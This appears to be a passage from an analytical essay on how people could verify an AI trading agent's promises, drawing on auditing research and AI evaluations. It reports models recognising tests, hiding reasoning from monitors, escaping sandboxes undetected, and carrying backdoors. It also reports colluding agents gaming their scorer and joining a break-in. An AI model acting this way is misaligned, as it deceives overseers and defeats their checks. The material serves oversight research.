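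The growers have an advantage over these investigators because they already have two explanations to test: that the agent will underpay them and that it will sell their data. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigating agent often had good evidence but failed to think of the right explanation, although testing an explanation was easy. Current models would probably also investigate better than Claude Haiku 4.5. But narrow retraining of this kind can leave readable traces in a network, and a disposition that emerged in ordinary training might leave fewer.

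### When the agent can recognise a test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and switched to a low-emission mode. An attestation would not have helped the inspectors, because the cars they tested were running exactly the software that Volkswagen sold. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) use this case to argue that AI testing assumes behaviour during a test is informative about behaviour afterwards, and that this assumption may soon fail. An agent can behave differently during a test without consciously intending to deceive, as the cars did.

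They illustrate the problem with an AI system that has a 50% chance of being dishonest. Its developer runs 1,000 tests, rejects the system if it finds a single violation, and otherwise uses it 10,000 times. The results depend almost entirely on what a dishonest system can recognise. The row about one real use in a hundred gives a figure for a case they discuss in general terms.

| The dishonest system | Chance that it passes every test | Violations in real use if it passes | Chance that a system that passed is dishonest |
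|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats at random 1% of the time | 0.004% | About 100 | Less than 1 in 20,000 |
| Cannot tell tests from real use, and chooses its most profitable rate of cheating | 37% | About 10 | 27% |
| Is certain about one real use in a hundred, and cheats only then | 100% | About 100 | 50% |
| Recognises every test | 100% | 10,000 | 50% |

A system that cheats only when it is certain it isn't being tested passes a million tests as easily as a thousand. With these figures, the system gains from this strategy once it can recognize slightly more than one in a thousand real uses with certainty. This is a problem for the growers, because a real market collapse would be very hard to mistake for a test. An auditor can write a report that puts the price at 45 cents, but an agent with internet access could check whether the newspapers, the commodity exchange and the company's bank balance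 show the same collapse.

The table also suggests making tests indistinguishable from real use, since testing then catches most cheats and keeps the rest to a low rate of cheating. The company could do this for the pricing part of its agent by letting it see only a market price, a weight and a supplier number, which an auditor can imitate perfectly. The agent would be less useful, since it could not read the news, but the growers could learn much more from testing it. The company could not restrict the whole agent this way if the agent also has to negotiate by email.

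### Reading the agent's reasoning

Kovařík and colleagues reproduce a passage in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 took a biology test after reading that a high score would prevent its release. It planned some wrong answers, then decided the situation looked like a test of its ethics and answered correctly. The evaluators know this because the model wrote down its reasoning.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research now depend on reading it. This reasoning seems to be the most direct evidence available of how a model is disposed to act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several leading laboratories and AISI, described it as a new but fragile opportunity for safety. In March 2026 OpenAI still found such reasoning generally easy to monitor.

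By December, several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The technical report behind that warning, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that some were weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

One of these properties is that models need to write in order to think. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The previous best was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a specified subject out of their written reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on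 how often models leave a subject out without being told.

Watching only what a model does is an incomplete check. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a program can reach). A monitor checked the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of the rounds, and AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

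OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, attributes the decline to ordinary progress in building models. Developers first train a model to predict text, and measure its errors as "perplexity", which is lower for a better model. Models with lower perplexity tend to be better at reasoning without writing, and some changes in network design also increase this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make a model better at controlling what its reasoning shows. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how well people can monitor a model, but Wang and colleagues conclude that monitoring will become harder as models improve.

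Developers can hardly avoid the problem by giving up on lower perplexity, because that is most of what they are aiming for in that stage of training. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), the blogger draganover wants every leading laboratory to publish how its models' unwritten reasoning changes with perplexity, as OpenAI has done. Developers may also be able to counteract the problem with extra training that makes written reasoning more revealing, as *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes. This training avoids rewarding the model for satisfying any particular monitor, so that it does not learn to evade one. But the paper accepts that no training objective can guarantee that a model has not become better at concealment.

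In the growers' case, the agent is more likely to leave written traces of a breach that requires more thought, at least for now. Deciding to pay 55 cents instead of 60 takes almost no thought, so even an older model could do it without writing down a reason. Selling the harvest data would take longer, since the agent would have to find a buyer, agree on a price and hide the payment over several weeks.

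### Every update reopens the question

A changed hash shows the growers that an auditor's finding no longer applies, but it doesn't show how the new version will behave. If the company updated its model every two months, the growers would deal with 30 versions in five years. Suppose each new version had a 2% chance of being one that would break the promise. Without checks, the chance of getting at least one such version would be about 45%. If the growers examined every version with a false-pass rate of 20% and rejected those that failed, the chance would still be about 11%. The contract also has to specify what happens after a failure. For example, the company might have to keep using the last approved version for the growers' orders, or pay them to leave.

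A company that rents its model can't keep the original version for all five years if the developer retires it. Keeping old software also means keeping its security flaws. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an early AI can bind its successor, which is the extreme form of this problem because the successor would also decide whether anybody may examine it.

A program's behaviour can change even when its hash does not. Kovařík and colleagues recall that HP's printers accepted other manufacturers' ink during testing and began to reject it after a firmware update. HP had programmed the new behaviour to start several months after the update, which made it harder to detect. A test on the day of the update would have found nothing wrong, and the firmware's hash would have been the same on the day the printers began to reject the ink.

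Updates are also a poor way to remove a bad disposition. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that some of their backdoors survive further training. An update can therefore remove the good behaviour an auditor found while leaving hidden behaviour the auditor missed.

### Promising only what people can check

The best reply to these difficulties is to ask the agent for a different kind of promise. The growers can ask for actions they can check as they happen, rather than rely on the agent's disposition for five years, and they can arrange the deal so they can stop before they have much to lose. A hidden aim then matters only if the agent can get at the money.

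The price floor fits this approach well. Suppose each order is for 5,000 kilos. Before each delivery leaves the orchard, the company pays €3,000, or 60 cents a kilo, into an account at a bank that both sides trust. The bank releases the money when the weighbridge reports the weight. The growers then get at least 60 cents for every kilo they ship, whether the agent is honest, forgetful or backdoored. A program could replace the bank, but it would also need the weighbridge reading. Allen and colleagues explain that the technology for feeding outside data into such programs can guarantee where a reading came from but not that it is correct, so someone still has to calibrate the weighbridge.

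Checking every order doesn't ensure that the agent will place any. In a bad year, it can keep its promise never to pay less than 60 cents a kilo by buying no apples. The growers have replanted their land for this contract, so they also need a promise to buy, for example, a million kilos a year. If the market price falls to 45 cents, breaking that promise saves the company €150,000 in one season. The growers could ask for a deposit of that amount at the start of each year and keep it if the company hasn't bought the million kilos by the end of the harvest. At 5% interest, tying up the money costs the company €7,500 a year. The deposits turn a five-year promise into five one-year promises, each backed by money, and the growers will know by a fixed date if the company stops paying them. Covering a fall to 30 cents would require a deposit twice as large, so the growers have to decide how bad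 a year they want to cover.

The promise never to resell their data cannot be recast in this way. It covers everything the agent will ever do with the files, including things nobody sees, so no single event shows that the agent has kept it. The growers also hand over everything of value at the start. People who released a superintelligence in return for a promise about the future would do the same on a far larger scale, because they could not refuse the next step after seeing how it behaved.

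The growers can limit how much the company receives. If only an approved enclave can decrypt the data, the agent's disposition matters much less, and an updated version can't read anything until the growers approve it. They could also release harvest dates one week at a time, because a date is of little use to a rival after the harvest. Yields and costs stay useful for years, so the growers might give those only as rough ranges. If the company already has a readable copy of the exact figures, the growers can rely only on the agent's disposition and the company's fear of a lawsuit.

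## Do auditors stay independent of the companies they audit?

An auditor's report of "no breaches found" tells the growers something only if the auditor would have reported any breaches it found at the trading company. Sceptics point out that the audited company usually chooses and pays the auditor. Defenders reply that an auditor's reputation is worth more to it than any single client. Neither side can easily prove its point, because outsiders seldom find out what an honest auditor would have reported.

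### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment on auditors' independence, run with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, India. A court had introduced compulsory environmental audits in this industrial state in 1996. Each plant in the study had to hire a certified private firm to audit it. The firm's auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the regulator.

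The rules included sensible safeguards. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But the plants chose their auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

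The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. For 233 of them, picked by lot, the researchers and the regulator changed the rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not replace that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover an honest audit and a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
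4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of those plants, which let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with the actual pollution under both sets of rules.

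Auditors' reports under the old system were largely false. Auditors reported only 7% of plants over the legal limit for dust and soot from boilers, but 59% were over it in the repeat readings. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' figures were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings, apparently because auditors who invented figures chose ones that would pass without looking too good.

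The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. The table covers all pollutants. The figures for the new rules and both false-pass rates are rough calculations from the paper's estimates.

| | Plant chooses and pays | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat readings within the limit | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Auditors' readings within the limit | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
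| Implied false-pass rate | 65% | 14% |

The true false-pass rates may be somewhat higher, because readings that auditors wrongly failed would offset those they wrongly passed. Still, the change is large enough to matter for AI agents. If a check passes every honest agent and 65% of dishonest ones, an agent profits from breaking any promise that would cost more to keep than 35% of the deal's value to it. With a false-pass rate of 14%, that limit rises to 86%.

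In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied, so better auditors cannot explain the improvement.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each one separately. The pollution that auditors reported rose sharply when accuracy began to affect their pay, which suggests that the bonus helped. Audit firms whose readings had recently been repeated also became more accurate at plants under the old rules, probably because they began to expect checks there too. The researchers think the changes depended on one another. Without repeat readings, an auditor could keep the higher fee or share it with the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, even an auditor who expected repeat readings would want a reputation for leniency.

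Honest reports also led the plants to pollute somewhat less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at those in the comparison group. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, at the plants that had been the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

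The regulator's habits probably explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it exceeded the limit by less than 50%. Plants just over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The growers' contract should therefore state what happens if their accountant finds a breach, including a small one.

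The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people repeating the readings might eventually collude with the auditors. The researchers tentatively estimate the extra cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

### Credit ratings and breast implants

In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hires the auditor directly. The best-known failure of such a market involved credit rating agencies, which grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that assembled mortgage bonds paid for the ratings. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that one agency, Moody's, had given its highest grade to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of those that received this grade in 2006.

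Bad forecasting explains some of this, since many people who didn't sell ratings also misjudged American house prices. But two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that the fees also contributed. Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside one agency that judged the same bundles of debt. The internal surveillance team was more accurate than the team closer to the business side, and the gap between their assessments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by bond issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

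Reputation alone probably can't keep auditors honest, since it failed to do so for the few credit rating agencies that dominated their market, even though they had little to sell except their credibility. In 2008 New York's attorney general got them to agree to be paid up front, which weakened the link between fees and favorable ratings, but issuers still chose which agency to use.

An auditor can also fail without wanting to please anyone. In 2010, French inspectors discovered that the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification body, had approved PIP's quality system, and PIP needed that approval to sell its implants in the European Union. According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, all of them announced, and never inspected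 its business records or had the implants examined. The patient who brought the case argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the industrial silicone.

The court ruled that EU law at the time did not impose a general duty on certification bodies to make surprise visits, test products or read business records, unless they had evidence that something was wrong. So TÜV Rheinland could follow the rules and still miss the fraud. The growers' accountant should be able to ask for any week's orders without notice, and should compare them with records the trading company does not control, such as the growers' bank statements.

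### When METR disagreed with Anthropic

Nobody has run an experiment like the one in Gujarat on AI evaluators. The closest evidence is what evaluators publish when they disagree with the company that gave them access. METR has published such disagreements with Anthropic more than once.

In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section on AI automating research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but it based this on other evidence and found the report's own evidence inadequate. The staff survey behind that evidence was small and had badly framed questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also wrote a second review to match the changes it expected Anthropic to make, but it published both and advised people to read the original.

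The disagreement in November was over how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, put the increase at "not yet by a factor of 2", according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR had read the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was defensible, but it made the acceleration look smaller than Anthropic's own numbers did.

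A factor of two also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets thresholds for this kind of acceleration. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's evaluators agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing in a post that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

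METR published its own assessment the same day. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. METR's report disclosed that the team was not unanimous.

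Readers can check only part of METR's evidence. The main public evidence is a combined benchmark score, which rose at 1.9 times its earlier rate. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR settled on about two partly because of evidence that Anthropic had redacted. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that it could hardly describe some of the redactions without revealing what they hid. Brinsa quotes METR's view that readers have to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary.

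METR therefore reported a higher figure than its host had, which most auditors under Gujarat's old rules did not do, and Anthropic allowed the disagreement to be published. But this bad news was fairly easy for Anthropic to accept. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already named AI's growing part in building new AI as his first concern in September, and customers are unlikely to leave a company because its products are improving twice as fast. A finding that forced Anthropic to withdraw a profitable model would be a much harder test for both organizations.

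### The case against METR's independence

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, and named METR as an example. The blogger Gyges (2026) thinks the comparison is absurd and raises four objections in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written in September, before METR's November reports.

METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Accountants must withdraw from an audit if they have close personal relationships with the people they would examine. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the same rules, and proposes that it hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest.

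METR accepts no cash from AI companies, but it does accept free use of their models, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. At Anthropic, METR mostly used this access to analyse data, according to Bot Mutiny. Gyges also traces a less direct financial connection between METR and Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation from which METR split off. It later funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and that programme gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to end up at METR, but admits to having no proof.

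METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges doubts that METR could record what Anthropic is doing, let alone check it.

**Power.** A bank cannot expel its supervisor. Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, and METR's staff know it.

METR's November reports weaken the crudest form of the first objection, that friends will never publish anything unwelcome. Friendship could still affect which questions the evaluators ask and how they word an awkward finding, and outsiders cannot see either. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Max Bazerman and others, who argue that auditors deeply involved with a client cannot stay impartial even if they try. The Gujarat results show that better incentives can still make reports more honest. But those auditors spent about three days a year at a plant, while an embedded evaluator shares an office with the company's staff for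 weeks or months.

The number of auditors matters less when the question is narrow. Two and a half people contradicted Anthropic on the pace of its research, but they could not have examined every place where the company runs its models.

The hardest objection to answer is that companies have power over their auditors. In Gujarat, lenient auditors hoped to be hired again. METR refuses fees, but it still needs companies to give it access again, and access to unreleased information may be worth more to a research organisation than money. During the autumn assessment, Anthropic could turn down individual requests, though Brinsa reports that it gave METR more than METR had expected.

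A company could also buy its assessor. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire, one of its four embedded assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused, but few small firms can assess a customer with complete detachment if that customer might buy them for a large sum.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators inside a company depend on employees who will talk to them frankly. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the three, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped investigate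 the break-in at Hugging Face.

OpenAI and three safety researchers it fired disagree about why they were dismissed. The researchers believe OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information (Huo, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). The researchers also accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI called their conduct a "significant breach of trust" and denied that the decision had anything to do with their raising concerns.

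Outsiders cannot tell who is right. The three were employees, not auditors, and any company may dismiss people who leak its secrets. Their open letter raises a separate worry that the dismissals and what OpenAI said about them have made former colleagues afraid to speak. This could be true even if OpenAI had good grounds, because employees act on what they believe happened. OpenAI's embedded assessors began work within weeks. Apollo Research already faces limits on publishing what employees tell it, and a nervous researcher would probably tell it less.

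### The minimum conditions and the Gujarat rules

On 18 September, more than 100 people signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, along with people who work for METR, Transluce and other evaluators, and so have an interest in the terms. They want AI companies to meet at least five conditions:

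1. Evaluators have full editorial control. AI companies do not own or govern them, do no other significant business with them and never make payment depend on the findings.
2. Each company lets in several organisations with different expertise, and they may publish their disagreements.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak to the company's board directly. The company may redact evidence only for a limited time and only to protect a few interests, such as intellectual property and security.
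4. The company cannot retaliate over unflattering findings, and the evaluators' funding would survive such findings.
5. Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes fairly close to meeting several of these conditions. METR controls its own methods and conclusions, takes no payment and has employee-like access. Anthropic also works with other evaluators. Anthropic's reason for the redactions would probably count as protecting intellectual property, but the signatories would also want the redactions to expire. The arrangement does not fully protect METR from retaliation as long as Anthropic can withdraw access at will.

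OpenAI meets the second condition by having four assessors. It does not meet the fifth, because Transluce says it has less access than an employee. Transluce's promise to publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally also appears to conflict with the third. The dismissals showed that employees who speak to an evaluator lack protection, and none of the five conditions provides it.

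The Gujarat rules dealt with a different side of the problem:

| Change in Gujarat | Nearest condition in the letter | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider assigned auditors at random | None | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose all four |
| A central fund paid a flat fee | Pay never depends on findings, and funding survives bad news | No fee, but free use of models | Varies; Transluce takes no fee |
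| Other inspectors repeated a fifth of the readings | Several evaluators, who may disagree in public | No repeat checks announced | Each assessor has its own subject |
| Accurate auditors earned more | None | No | No |

The Gujarat researchers changed who picks the auditor, who pays and who checks the auditor's work. The signatories mostly want to settle what evaluators may see and publish, so an evaluator could satisfy all five conditions and still be inside the company only because the company allows it. The Gujarat plants also faced a regulator that punished the worst offenders. A bad report from METR carries no automatic penalty, though the signatories want such conditions to be codified and enforced eventually.

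AI companies could adopt more of the Gujarat rules. They could pay into a common fund that assigns the evaluators, and a second team with access to the redacted evidence could repeat a random part of the first team's work. Readers would then not have to rely on METR's judgment alone. Assigning evaluators by lottery would work poorly for now, because so few organisations can do the work, and METR already does it at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Evaluators also need time to learn how a company builds its models, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases.

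The growers could copy the whole design for their accountant. Several cooperatives could keep a joint list of accountants, pick one at random each season, pay a fixed fee from a small levy on members and have a second accountant repeat one check in five. Duflo and colleagues also mention the economist David Rahman's idea of secretly changing something to see whether the monitor reports it. The growers could slip one altered payment record, showing 55 cents a kilo, into the papers they give the accountant. If the accountant didn't report it, they would know not to rely on the audit.

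A similar trick would give the growers' data some protection. The growers could add an invented orchard to the files they send the trading company, with a telephone number that appears nowhere else. If a rival buyer rang that number, they would know somebody had passed the files on, even if an auditor had found nothing.

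## Would a verifier model side with the AI it checks?

Human auditors are often lenient with a company that can hire them again. A verifier model has no use for the fee, but the trading agent might offer it something else. If AI agents can make bargains that people cannot join, the trading agent could make one with the growers' own verifier. The verifier could leave a fault out of its report, and the agent could do the same when it next checks the verifier's work.

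### Whether many AI systems would collude

K. Eric Drexler thinks people can prevent such deals by design. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) rejects the common assumption that several superintelligent systems would inevitably act as one. People could have many AI systems answer questions and criticise one another's answers, and collusion would get harder as the number and variety of systems increased. The last column of the table applies these two conditions to the growers.

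| Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if | What the growers could do |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems have to join | Many have to join | Use several verifiers |
| It works even when some refuse | One refusal exposes it | Follow up a fault that any verifier reports |
| The systems have similar histories and goals | Their histories differ and their goals conflict | Use different developers' models, and reward them for finding faults |
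| They communicate freely | Messages pass through few channels | Keep verifiers from contacting the agent or one another |
| They deal repeatedly and see the results | Each makes a single decision | Start every check with no memory of earlier ones |
| They all know what situation they are in | They don't | Keep the choice of verifiers secret |

If each verifier had an independent 90% chance of joining a deal, five verifiers would all stay quiet 59% of the time, but twenty would all stay quiet only 12% of the time. Twenty copies of one model would probably all decide the same way, so running more copies would add little protection.

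Drexler claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so finding one that fails does not refute him. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he asks what conditions would make collusion a losing strategy even for a completely self-interested superintelligence.

Yudkowsky thinks this underestimates the systems. If twenty of them are far more intelligent than people and would all gain by cooperating, he considers it arrogant to expect that people could arrange things so that they don't cooperate. The systems might not need to communicate. Each could consider the range of systems it might be facing, estimate how likely they are to cooperate, and cooperate if the chance is high enough. Their goals would not have to be similar, as long as each gained something. People would be left out because they cannot predict the AIs well enough to make a similar conditional offer. If people could, they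 could bargain directly with a single AI and would not need AIs to watch one another.

Two AIs with exactly opposite goals might refuse to cooperate, but Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can set an AI's goals so precisely with current training methods. He also thinks building AIs to detect one another's deceptions is dangerous, because it gives them practice reasoning about minds and deceit.

Yudkowsky accepts that fairly weak AIs might fail to cooperate, so he and Drexler disagree less about the growers' verifier than about a superintelligence. The verifier also has no obvious reason to side with the trading agent, since two AI models don't share an interest in the price of apples just because both are neural networks. If the growers reliably reward it for finding faults, it may do better by siding with them. But Drexler's case is strongest for a large, varied group of systems, and much weaker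 for two similar models that debate each other without restrictions.

### Programs that partly know each other

In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues tested a rule similar to Yudkowsky's, which is to cooperate when the other side is likely enough to cooperate. In the original program games, each program reads the other's full text, but the programs in this study receive only clues about their opponent. The researchers had AI oversight in mind, where two AIs might each gain by reporting the other but would both do better if neither did. Cooperation between the programs therefore represents collusion against people.

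Each program receives a list of the programs it might be facing, with a probability for each. It adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with if it were sure of their identity, and cooperates if the total reaches a fixed threshold, called its caution. For example, DUPOC is a program that defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Suppose its caution is 80%, and its clues suggest a 50% chance that the opponent is another DUPOC, a 35% chance that it always cooperates and a 15% chance that it always defects. The first two add up to 85%, so DUPOC cooperates. If vaguer clues lowered the total to 70%, it would defect.

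In the experiments, eight programs played a Prisoner's Dilemma with clues about their opponent's identity. Some clues came from how programs behaved against others, and some from how similar their code was. Transparency was the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the clues removed, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Duclaux and colleagues worked out the stable outcomes and simulated populations in which high-scoring programs multiplied. They did both for 101 levels of transparency and nine levels of caution.

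Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. With caution at 0.8 and transparency at 0.47, both programs defected in every stable outcome. When transparency reached 0.48, full cooperation became stable, and every simulated population reached it. Less cautious programs needed less information. With caution at 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for clues from behaviour and 0.07 for clues from code. Programs that required certainty cooperated only at full transparency.

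The pattern did not hold in a few narrow ranges of low transparency, where populations cycled without settling. Some results assume a particular answer to an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appeared at high transparency, but without a single threshold.

Duclaux and colleagues expect the same effect in leading language models, but they tested only eight tiny programs, so 0.48 can't be taken as a safety limit for real agents. The abruptness of the effect is still a reason for caution. If real agents behave similarly, several small increases in openness could have no visible effect before the next one made collusion possible.

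### A verifier that the agent cannot read

The growers' verifier needs as much access to the trading agent as possible, but two AIs may collude more easily when they have more information about each other.

In the experiments, however, both programs learned the same amount about each other, whereas a verifier can read an agent that cannot read it. Duclaux and colleagues' result on players who can swap their program unnoticed also covers this one-sided case. Even if only one player can make such a swap, that player takes the action that is best for it, given what the other does, in every stable outcome where neither player randomizes.

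Suppose the growers reward their verifier for every fault it finds, and the agent cannot tell whether a verifier will report faults or keep quiet. The agent then cannot offer favours only to verifiers that will keep quiet. Since the verifier does better by reporting whether or not it gets a favour, the agent has no reason to offer one. The growers can therefore make the agent very transparent to the verifier without this kind of collusion, as long as the verifier is not transparent to the agent.

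The trading company will let an AI auditor in an enclave read its code only if it can confirm what the auditor is, because the auditor sees its secrets. In one design, both sides know exactly which open model the enclave runs. The company's agent could then run a copy of that model and find out how it responds to various offers. As a compromise, the enclave could choose at random from ten models that both sides had approved, and attest only that it had done so. The company would know that the auditor was acceptable without its agent knowing which model it had to persuade.

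Secrecy helps less if the verifier and the agent are built on the same model, since the agent can guess how the verifier will behave by considering what it would do in the verifier's place. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, models cooperated more readily with opponents described as similar to them.

### The OpenAI agents that worked together

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed account of AI agents cooperating against their instructions. In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on separate hacking exercises, many of which had mistakenly been made impossible to solve. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to leave one another messages, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. They were mostly trying to trick the program that would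 score their work. About 700 joined the break-in at Hugging Face, largely to try to learn how that program worked.

More than 90% of the 533 agents already using the message board when the attack began soon took part, even though they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. METR describes one agent that refused and called the activity malicious. In Drexler's scheme, a single refusal can stop a conspiracy, but only if it reaches somebody who will act on it.

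Some agents ran experiments to get results that would help the others, even though this was likely to ruin their own scores. METR attributes some of the cooperation to a general inclination to help peers. About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal model, and one researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases.

The agents also had trouble verifying one another. After one accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 published cryptographic keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. A signature shows who sent a message but not whether the sender is honest, and one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. So hundreds of agents cooperated without reading one another's weights or proving anything about one another's programs.

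The incident does not refute Drexler, because the agents were very similar, communicated freely and dealt with one another repeatedly, all of which he expects to help collusion. It does show that having many agents gives little protection when most of them are copies. It offers little support for Yudkowsky's picture of careful strategic reasoning. None of the agents was assigned to check another, so the incident is not a case of a verifier accepting a bribe.

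METR's own method comes closer to testing a verifier. Its three investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. METR found that Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change with a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR had a second copy of Sol review the case, and that copy suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents had approved the change.

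METR found no specific sign that Sol had lied, but could not rule it out. The investigators also worried that reading about collusion might have made Sol more likely to collude. But poor judgment could have produced the same summaries, and METR found many ordinary errors in Sol's work, such as overlooking a large amount of data for an early chart.

### When verifiers make the same mistake

Two verifiers that tend to miss the same problems can both approve a dishonest agent without colluding. Preventing them from communicating does not stop this.

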